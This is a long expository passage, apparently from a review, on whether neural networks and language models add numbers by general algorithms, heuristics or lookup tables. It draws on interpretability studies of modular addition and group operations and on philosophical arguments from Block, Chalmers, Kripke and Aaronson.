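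Lindsey and colleagues describe the features that combine two last digits as a lookup table. A complete table would have 100 entries, each of which helps with 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, whereas each entry in a table of whole sums would help with only one. A person who has memorized the one-digit sums reuses them in a similar way.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary arithmetic, for example in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same stored digit sums in quite different contexts.

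It is less clear how often the model adds this way. The researchers chose examples where their method worked, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also left open how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition and works out which numbers to add.

### Whether the accounts conflict

All four accounts include ways to narrow down an answer's size and ways to find its remainder or last digit. They use different terms partly because the researchers looked at different points in the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the weighted sum that enters each neuron, while Nikankin and colleagues examined each neuron's output.

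A single neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose its input is cos(2π(a + b − 65)/100) − 0.94, and it outputs zero when the input is negative. The input is a smooth wave, but the neuron is active only when the sum is between 60 and 70 or between 160 and 170. Someone who looked only at its output could reasonably call it a heuristic for "6 in the tens place".

The heuristics account doesn't rule out rotation. A neuron can respond to results that end in 8 only if the model has already combined information about both last digits, and classifying the neuron doesn't explain how the model did so. It could have used rotation or a table of digit pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence doesn't show which, because they did not find the step that performs the rotation.

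The accounts differ over what to call the result. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorization, while Kantamneni and Tegmark see evidence that models learn complex mathematical algorithms. If the estimate were always off by less than 5, combining it with the correct last digit would solve every two-digit sum, and the procedure would be a general algorithm for those sums. It may still fail on longer numbers, because the model would need either an equally accurate estimate or more exact final digits.

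Different models may also use different methods. The evidence for the helix is strongest in GPT-J, the most detailed evidence for heuristics comes from Llama3-8B, and the digit-pair features come from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that rotation could be one of several methods a model uses together.

### An experiment to separate rotation from lookup

Rotation and lookup predict the same new answer when one whole number replaces another, but moving a number by a fraction of a step could distinguish them. In 36 + 59, researchers could shift each number by 0.3 of a step on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, which encode the last digit, and leave its size unchanged.

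If the model adds by rotation, the two shifts add up to 0.6 of a step. The result is closer to 6 than to 5, so the last digit should change to 6. If the model instead looks up the nearest pair of digits, that pair is still 6 and 9, so the answer should still end in 5.

Researchers would have to try shifts of many sizes, because lookup features that respond gradually might also change the answer at some point. No actual number has these in-between positions, so the edited activations could disrupt the model in ways that neither account predicts. The test would be most informative on a model where researchers had already looked for both the helix and the digit-pair features on the same problems.

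### Numbers that span several tokens

The Llama 3 models receive every number from 0 to 999 as a single token, and the studies of open models used problems whose answers also fit in one token. The model can therefore choose the whole answer at once by combining the answer's approximate size with its last digit. A model that writes one digit at a time instead has to predict each carry in advance.

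Nikankin and colleagues warn that the same analysis might lead to different conclusions for models that read numbers as single digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark give the example of Gemma-2-9B, which splits numbers into digits and must use additional steps to combine them. Those steps might resemble what Quirke and Barez (2023) found in a much smaller network. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, they report that a one-layer transformer trained on longer sums handled the digits in parallel, with different algorithms for different positions.

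Even in Llama3-8B, sums of 1,000 or more take several tokens to write, so none of these accounts explains how a language model adds very long numbers.

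## When several algorithms fit the same network

A single neuron in a language model can be consistent with both the rotation and heuristics accounts of arithmetic. The same problem occurs in other networks, where several explanations may pass every test researchers apply.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the data. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, so the sum does not identify them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards.

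Without identifiability, we may not know which algorithm a network runs, or even whether it runs an algorithm or uses a lookup table. These doubts are separate, since we could be sure that a network adds by a general rule without knowing whether it rotates points or carries digits.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

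- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables, so we might expect tests of a network's internal states to tell them apart.

One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every assignment of logic gates to its neurons that was consistent with their activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate variables in every interchange intervention.

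| What they counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Interpreted circuits in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches between neurons and the two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect matches, each in more than one place. The researchers list 56 XOR formulas of the relevant depth, so testing more of them might have produced more matches.

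The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

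These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and the same algorithm counts again each time it matches a different set of neurons. But looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

The XOR results are strong evidence that standard tests can fail to identify an algorithm, but we can learn little from them about rules and lookup tables. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a formula for it is hardly different from a table. The second formula above lists the two inputs whose answer is 1, and the first rules out the two whose answer is 0.

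Méloux and colleagues point out that we may not always need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. If we want a single explanation, the researchers suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

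### Fitting any algorithm to any network

In larger networks, researchers can't list every possible match, so they train a mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of mapping. The simplest assigns each variable to a set of neurons. A linear mapping assigns each variable to directions in the activations, as in distributed alignment search. A nonlinear mapping first passes the activations through another neural network that can be run in reverse after the swap.

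They prove that if the mapping can be as complex as we like, any algorithm fits any network in swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
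5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

These assumptions are fairly weak. The second almost always holds in a transformer with random weights if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every possible output.

Under these assumptions, the mapping itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Since the activations always identify the input, a complex enough mapping can compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. It could even do this with a lookup table that has an entry for every case. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

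This result means that a perfect score on these swap tests is no evidence against a lookup table when the mapping is unrestricted. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 using a separate hidden unit for each of the 12,769 input pairs. It is always right, and its hidden units distinguish every pair. If it also has enough layers and neurons to match the steps of rotation, or of any other correct way of adding, some mapping will make it pass every swap test for that algorithm.

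The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to return "true" if both pairs, or neither, contained identical items. The proposed algorithm checked each pair separately. It fit all three layers almost perfectly with a nonlinear mapping, but with a linear one it fit the third layer much worse than the first two. The most complex mapping scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

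A later experiment used the indirect-object task with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, but a nonlinear mapping fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a linear mapping's score roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and approached 100% only at the end. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model, so the mapping may have learned part of the task itself.

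Some trained mappings failed. An algorithm that copied the first of the four items forward scored about 50% with all three kinds of mapping, probably because the nonlinear mapping was too small. In the indirect-object task, a mapping trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names. This suggests that the mapping had memorized something about its training names, and that researchers should test mappings on inputs that differ from the training data in this way.

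Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe the network represents the relevant variables as directions. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, as they do with probes, and there is no agreed way to do so. Their results also suggest training the same kind of mapping on an untrained network as a simple control. If the mapping scores just as well there, its score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

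### The clock and the pizza

For addition modulo 59, Zhong and colleagues found that networks of similar design can learn two algorithms. One is the rotation algorithm, which they call the "clock". Networks with fixed, equal attention to both numbers learned the other, the "pizza", which places the numbers on the same kind of circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

Averaging the positions of two numbers on a clock face can give their sum on a 12-hour clock. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so finding the line nearest the midpoint gives the sum. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

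The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but some are nearly opposite.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm always gives the right answer a score of 1, while the pizza algorithm's score for it depends on how far apart the two numbers are on a circle with 0 to 58 in order. That score is 1 if the numbers are equal, 0.70 if they are 15 apart and 0.03 if they are 29 apart.

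The pizza algorithm also doesn't need to multiply its inputs. It can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

Zhong and colleagues developed two tests to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two numbers' embeddings have the same effect on a score. The effects should be the same in the pizza algorithm, because it uses only the average of the embeddings. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs the same distance apart, divided by the variation among all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on distance.

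| Test | Expected for the pizza | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | Close to 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" checked the result by keeping only one circle at a time in the embedding of the fixed-attention network. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%, so a fairly good fit to one algorithm does not rule out another. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely at certain distances between the two inputs, as expected from the pizza algorithm. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because each circle has different pairs on opposite sides.

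When the researchers gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger change before they switched. Some networks may use both at once, on different circles.

Many networks did not clearly use either algorithm. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that got every held-out pair right had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left their algorithms for later study. Some of these networks could be using heuristics, despite their perfect held-out accuracy.

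### One description for both algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

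These lists are cosets. The exact method needs a modulus with suitable factors, such as 91 (7 × 13), and primes such as 59 and 113 have none. The paper therefore introduces approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a particular frequency.

For 100 + 50 modulo 113, the right answer is 37. On the circle for frequency 14, the numbers within two places of 37 are 21, 29, 37, 45 and 53. On the circle for frequency 35, they are 8, 37, 66, 79 and 108. Only 37 is in both groups, so a network can find the answer if some of its neurons respond to each group and it adds up their effects.

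The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the paper's formula, four randomly chosen frequencies for modulus 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every other answer by more than 0.4. A modulus ten times as large needs six frequencies for a 50% chance of a 0.6 lead. The paper reports that the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically, whether they used the clock, the pizza or an MLP without attention.

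The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. The paper compares the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. At that level of detail, one description covers both, but we can't use it to predict which pairs a network with a single circle will get wrong. Those errors can be predicted from the pizza algorithm, so we still need to know which version the network uses.

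Evidence for either the clock or the pizza algorithm is evidence against a memorized table of pairs, because each algorithm applies the same steps to every pair of numbers. The dispute over which one the networks use therefore doesn't cast doubt on whether they follow a rule.

### Representations and cosets in group multiplication

A similar dispute concerns groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, and in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. These rearrangements form 14,400 ordered pairs.

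Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combined element ab.
3. Multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate c, and add up the diagonal entries to get that candidate's score.

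The score is highest when c equals ab. For modular addition, the matrices describe rotations and the algorithm becomes the clock.

In a network trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. One assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix, and the other assigns it 1 or −1 depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Keeping only the part of the scores explained by these representations reduced the loss on held-out pairs by 70%. Removing the 4 × 4 matrices for ab, the combination of inputs a and b, from the neuron activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than blind guessing.

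Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings as memorized lookup tables, but these tables store single elements rather than pairs, as in modular addition. The neurons combine the matrices in the same way for every pair.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same algorithm in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with different random starting weights. The networks did not all learn the same representations, or even the same number of them. The researchers concluded that the general method is universal but its details vary between networks.

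*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studied networks trained on permutations and reached a different conclusion. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, it used identical training conditions but found circuits based on cosets, and it rejected the claim that every network uses representations. With five objects, one coset is the set of 24 rearrangements that move the first object to the third position. Identifying which coset of this kind contains the answer for each object leaves only one possible rearrangement.

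These accounts are hard to separate using the network's scores, because they can predict exactly the same scores. In the 4 × 4 representation, a candidate's score is the number of objects it puts in the same position as the right answer does, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and a candidate that differs by one swap scores 2. A network that checked five cosets and counted the matches would give them 5 and 3. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the two networks would behave identically.

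Recovering the matrices from the neurons may not settle the dispute either. Chughtai and colleagues extracted the 4 × 4 matrices almost exactly with a linear transformation, but neurons that together detect every "object i moves to position j" coset also contain enough information to recover those matrices linearly. The accounts differ in how the network combines a and b to get this information, so researchers need to examine that step.

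*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* tried to bring the two accounts together. It describes a further circuit based on what it calls ρ-sets, where ρ stands for a representation. Compact proofs supported this explanation in many of the networks, but not all. Even a successful proof doesn't rule out another explanation that would lead to an equally good proof.

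*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* suggests another connection between the results. Ordinary cosets are a special case of approximate cosets, so the same description might cover both permutations and modular addition. The paper presents this as a conjecture to test on other groups. As with the clock and the pizza, both accounts describe steps shared by many pairs, so the dispute is about which general method the networks use.

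### Comparing networks without interpreting them

We may be able to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that avoids choosing between the many explanations of a single network. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The test approximates this as follows:

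1. Make two variants of each network by changing components that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether the two variants of the first network have activations more similar to each other's than to those of a variant of the second.
3. Do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat many times, and let s be the total number of "yes" answers in n rounds.

Similarity means how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the number of "yes" answers out of 2n. If the networks are indistinguishable, about half the answers are "yes", so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If each network's variants are always more similar to each other than to the other network's variants, s is 2n and the score is 0.

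Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

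They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier studies had found that models within each family used the same circuit but that the two families used different ones. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier work, but models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could by themselves make their activations similar.

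The test requires no description of the algorithm, only knowledge of which components researchers can safely change. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this knowledge from published circuits. If a circuit is incomplete, as the original indirect-object circuit was, some variants may not use the same algorithm as the original network.

None of the six known algorithms was a lookup table, so these experiments don't show whether the test can distinguish a table from a rule. Addition modulo 113 would be a good task for checking this. Researchers could build one network that stores all 12,769 pairs and another that uses rotation, and check that the test separates them. They could then compare a trained network with both. A high score with only one of them would be evidence about how the trained network adds, while low scores with both would mean it might use heuristics or an unfamiliar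 algorithm.

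## Whether the distinction is one of kind or of degree

A child who learns to add memorizes a table. The table has an entry for each pair of digits, with and without a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Each entry gives the digit to write and whether to carry. For 47 + 85, the entry for 7 and 5 without a carry gives 2 and a carry. The entry for 4 and 8 with a carry gives 3 and another carry, so the answer is 132. The rest of the method is a loop in which the child looks up a column, writes the digit, moves one column left and repeats. The same 200 entries work for numbers of any length.

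A general algorithm can therefore contain a lookup table. The school method is general because it uses the same entries again and again, but reuse comes in amounts. Someone could memorize the sums of two-digit groups instead, which would take 20,000 entries and halve the number of steps. Here are some options for adding two 12-digit numbers:

| Digits per group | Entries | Lookups per sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
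| 1 | 200 | 12 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 million | 4 |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹² | 2 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 1 |

(The 12-digit group needs no entries for an incoming carry, because there is only one group.)

The method with 12-digit groups is a lookup table for these sums, and the method with single digits is clearly an algorithm, but there is no row in between where the method changes from one to the other. Even the largest table could become part of an algorithm that works for numbers of any length if we doubled it to allow for carries and added a loop.

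The distinction has been viewed in four main ways. The first view is that a table and an algorithm differ in kind because of how their parts cause the answer. The second is that they differ in how the resources they need grow with the size of the problem. The third is that solutions lie on a continuum from less to more compressed. The fourth is that whether the difference is one of kind or degree depends on which inputs we consider and how closely we look. Most of the original arguments were about minds, so we have to adapt them to addition.

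### A machine that stores conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that passes the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Programmers store every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence from it. Each time the judge replies, the machine repeats the search using the whole conversation so far.

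The machine responds sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If a system can give all the right responses without being intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on the processing that produces the responses. The machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, with no people writing its entries, because its processing would be just as elementary.

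This is a strong case for a difference in kind at one extreme, because a store of separate answers remains a store however well it performs. The argument is much less informative about systems in between, because Block doesn't define the richer processing that intelligence needs, and allows that Martians might be intelligent through processes very different from ours.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program. Any program that runs for a limited time has a finite number of possible states, so if a computer model of a person could hold an hour's conversation, another program could unroll it into a tree of all its possible conversations. McDermott concludes that we should grant the tree whatever mental states we would grant the model.

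We can unroll the school method in the same way by running it on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and recording the 10,000 answers. But the school method uses each entry for many sums, while the unrolled table has a separate line for every sum. So even if McDermott is right about intelligence, unrolling a program removes the sharing that makes it a general algorithm.

In another of McDermott's examples, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. A pure tree needs a separate branch for every possible name, but a program with a single storage location for the name can merge all those branches. The storage location is an intermediate variable, and adding it moves the program one step away from a lookup table.

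### What it takes to implement a procedure

If causal structure determines whether a system follows a procedure, we need to know which structure counts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical system has the structure of every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* His example is a rock that passes through seven states in seven minutes. If we label the odd-numbered states A and the even-numbered ones B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as an automaton that alternates between A and B would. If labels like these were enough, every network would implement every procedure.

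Chalmers replies that to implement an automaton, a physical system must satisfy all of the automaton's transitions, including those that would happen only in other circumstances. The labels on the rock fit only one run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, weakens Putnam's claim, arguing only that over a finite period every open system implements an automaton's trace, the sequence of states it passes through on one run. We can't tell a rule from a table by looking at one trace, because the difference appears only when we compare many inputs.

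Even Chalmers's requirement allows some false positives. Suppose a system gives the right outputs, records all its inputs and has a dial with enough settings. Its internal state is then different for every history of inputs, so we can group the histories to match any simple automaton with the same outputs. A giant lookup table might therefore count as implementing an algorithm. The network that carries both numbers forward and then looks up the answer passes interchange interventions for the same reason.

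To exclude such cases, Chalmers describes procedures whose states have several parts, each of which occupies its own region of the system and can vary independently. The school method of addition has parts for the digits, the carry and the current column. If we change the carry halfway through a sum, the next digit of the answer has to change too, whereas a lookup table of whole sums has no carry to change.

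A fake can still pass if every part records the history of all the parts, but a fake with three parts then triples in size at every step. After 100 steps, it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. This growth rules out fakes of long computations but not of short ones. A network with three layers can run only three steps, so the fake would be 27 times as large.

Chalmers thinks even the impossibly large fakes should not count as implementations. One way to exclude them would be to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition, instead of a "highly disjunctive" one that treats the cases separately. But Chalmers doesn't know how to define this requirement precisely and leaves it as an open problem.

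That problem is very close to the original one, since a highly disjunctive mechanism is much like a lookup table. A general algorithm also can't require a uniform mechanism at every level, because the school method of addition handles each column with a 200-entry table. Evidence about causal structure can show that a network passes on a carry without showing whether it computes the carry or looks it up.

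### How the cost grows

The table of conversations would be impossibly large. Block estimates, on an admittedly arbitrary assumption, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence.

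Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that because the lookup table is finite, computability theory cannot show that a computer could never pass the Turing test. Such an argument would have to consider the computational resources required. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but a more efficient program might not.

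The same contrast applies to addition, where each extra digit per number makes a table of whole sums 100 times as large but adds only one step to the school method. Aaronson considers the gap between polynomial and exponential growth a useful middle ground. A smaller gap, such as n versus 2n steps, depends too much on technology and on how we model the problem, while the gap between finite and infinite ignores differences that we care about.

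Other writers go further and use this gap to separate minds from lookup tables, arguing that a compact program could hold a conversation only if it had abstract concepts and could reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. Slow growth is easier to defend as a sign of a general algorithm, since a solution that hardly grows as the problem gets larger must be reusing something.

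A trained network has a fixed size and a finite set of inputs, so the resources it uses don't grow. Aaronson discusses a similar difficulty with chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant, so growth rates alone can't explain why someone who knows the rules can't play perfectly. He answers that growth rates usually predict what happens at practical sizes, and we can rely on them until we have evidence otherwise. Researchers can also train a series of networks on larger and larger versions of a task, as they did when they counted frequencies in modular addition. This shows how the solutions that training finds tend to grow, but a single network in the series could still be an exception.

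We also have to decide which problems belong to the series. Aaronson gives the example of asking whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. This is hard for a person who treats it as a question about large numbers in general, but easy for one who notices that the number ends in 0. Similarly, 4,000 + 3,000 is both a four-digit sum and a sum of round thousands. A network could answer it with a method that works for all round thousands but few other numbers.

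Block considered a definition of intelligence that required a system to avert exponential growth, but he thought it was ambiguous. If "avert" means avoid altogether, people may not qualify, because our own methods may only postpone the growth long enough. If postponing it is enough, some version of the conversation machine might qualify. The same ambiguity applies to a network that adds numbers of up to 20 digits correctly, but whose method would need an enormous number of parts for 40 digits.

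### Which rule a finite system follows

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person follows one rule and not another. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as a rule that gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both rules, so they don't show that you meant plus all along, even though you would now answer 125 to 68 + 57.

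Kripke argues that your dispositions don't settle the matter either. They are finite, since some numbers are too long for you to take in, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. He makes the same points about machines. A real calculator accepts only some numbers and can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended.

Part of the puzzle disappears for a trained network, because we can give it 68 and 57 and see what it does. If the domain is small enough to check completely, as it is for addition modulo 113, we can detect any deviation from the rule within that domain. The puzzle remains for inputs the network can't accept. We can't observe how it would add those numbers, so the claim that it has learned addition in general is an idealization.

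Evidence from inside the network is useful but limited. A network that follows quus needs some way to detect large numbers, like the extra attention head in Mohsenvand's proof. If researchers find no such part, they have a reason to expect that a larger network of the same design would keep adding correctly, though they have to decide what counts as the same design.

When a language model fails to carry when a column of digits sums to 10, it may be adding unreliably or following a slightly different rule perfectly. The usual solution is to prefer the simpler description, so we need a way to measure simplicity.

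### A continuum of compression

If simplicity means a short description, the difference between a rule and a table becomes one of degree. Aaronson presents a theorem by Leslie Valiant that connects a solution's length to how well it generalizes. Suppose we have a set H of candidate rules for answering yes-or-no questions, and one of them is correct. We draw

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

random examples, where |H| is the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all the examples will be right on at least a share 1 − ε of new cases drawn in the same way.

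A description of K bits can pick out one of 2ᴷ candidates, so the number of examples needed rises steadily with K. To be 99% confident of an error rate below 10%, we need about 740 examples for a 100-bit description and about 7,000 for a 1,000-bit one. The formula has no threshold that separates memorizing from using a rule.

McDermott reports that Dowe and Hajek proposed limiting a program taking the Turing Test to a reasonable size, so that it would have to compress information about the world. This would exclude the table of conversations, but someone would have to choose the size limit.

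### Two networks that add by heuristics

Networks that add correctly by combining many heuristics are a good test for these views. Suppose one such network adds any two numbers from 0 to 99. It has 20 rules for the answer's range, such as "between 130 and 139", and 10 rules for its last digit. One range rule and one last-digit rule together are enough to identify the answer.

A second network uses only remainders. Its rules detect what remains when the answer is divided by 2, 3, 5 or 7, which makes 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17 rules. Since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 is 210, no two numbers from 0 to 198 have the same four remainders. For longer numbers, this network needs remainders for more primes, and the first network needs more ranges:

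| Digits in each number | Entries in a table of whole sums | Rules for ranges and last digits | Rules for remainders | Entries in the school table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10,000 | 30 | 17 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 million | 210 | 28 | 200 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 200,010 | 77 | 200 |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 200 billion | 197 | 200 |

(These are counts of rules and entries, which may differ in size.)

By the standard of causal structure, neither network is a table of whole sums, because each rule contributes to many sums, and neither uses the school method, because there is no carry. But we would also need to know how each rule works. A network could detect answers from 130 to 139 by adding the two numbers and checking the size of the result, or by storing a list of the 645 pairs that give those answers. If it stored a list, much of the network would be a lookup table.

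The two networks differ clearly in how their number of rules grows. Each extra digit multiplies the number of range rules by about ten, whereas the number of remainder rules grows slowly. Calling both networks "bags of heuristics" hides this difference. The difference also shows that a solution made of many partial rules isn't necessarily inefficient.

For numbers of three or more digits, the range network is more compressed than the full table but less compressed than the school method. A short solution is not always general, however. With up to 12 digits, the remainder network has fewer rules than the school table has entries, but only the school method works unchanged on longer numbers.

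Whether a network counts as carrying out a general algorithm also depends on the domain. Both networks do so for numbers up to 99, since they are always right and share steps across inputs, but neither does for all whole numbers. A network that follows a general algorithm for the sum as a whole may still use a lookup table within each rule.

This doesn't make the distinction arbitrary. Chalmers points out that one system can implement several computations at once. We can choose which of them to describe, but our description is still objectively right or wrong.

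We also have to limit how freely we translate between a system and a description of it. Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall computes chess moves under some labelling of its states. To use the waterfall, we would have to turn a chess position into a state of the water and turn the resulting state back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that any program able to do this could play equally well without the waterfall. He concludes that a claim of equivalence is informative only if the translation is too simple to solve the problem itself. An unrestricted mapping can match any algorithm to any network, but the match is uninformative because the mapping can do the computation itself.

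The view that the distinction depends on domain and level fits these examples best, and it keeps what is right in the other views. A lookup table whose entries share no computation differs in kind from every other solution. The rest differ from one another by degree, in how much computation they share across inputs and how far they extend. We can clearly ask whether a network "has a general algorithm" only once we specify the inputs and the level of description.

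### Understanding in trained networks

The philosophers Millière and Buckner use the conversation machine to express the worry that a language model might perform well by retrieving what it has stored. They call for more research on models' internal mechanisms, as we would expect if behaviour alone can't rule out such a machine.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model forms an internal feature that connects different appearances of the same thing. At the second, it learns facts that connect these features and keeps track of changes. At the third, which they call principled understanding, it stops relying on a collection of memorized facts and finds a circuit that connects them.

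The third level sounds like a difference in kind, and the modular-addition network fits it well. But Beckmann and Queloz stress that language models often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, in ways that differ from human thought. They suggest asking how these models work, not only whether they understand. For a model that adds using heuristics, this would mean finding which sums each mechanism handles and what happens when the mechanisms give different answers.
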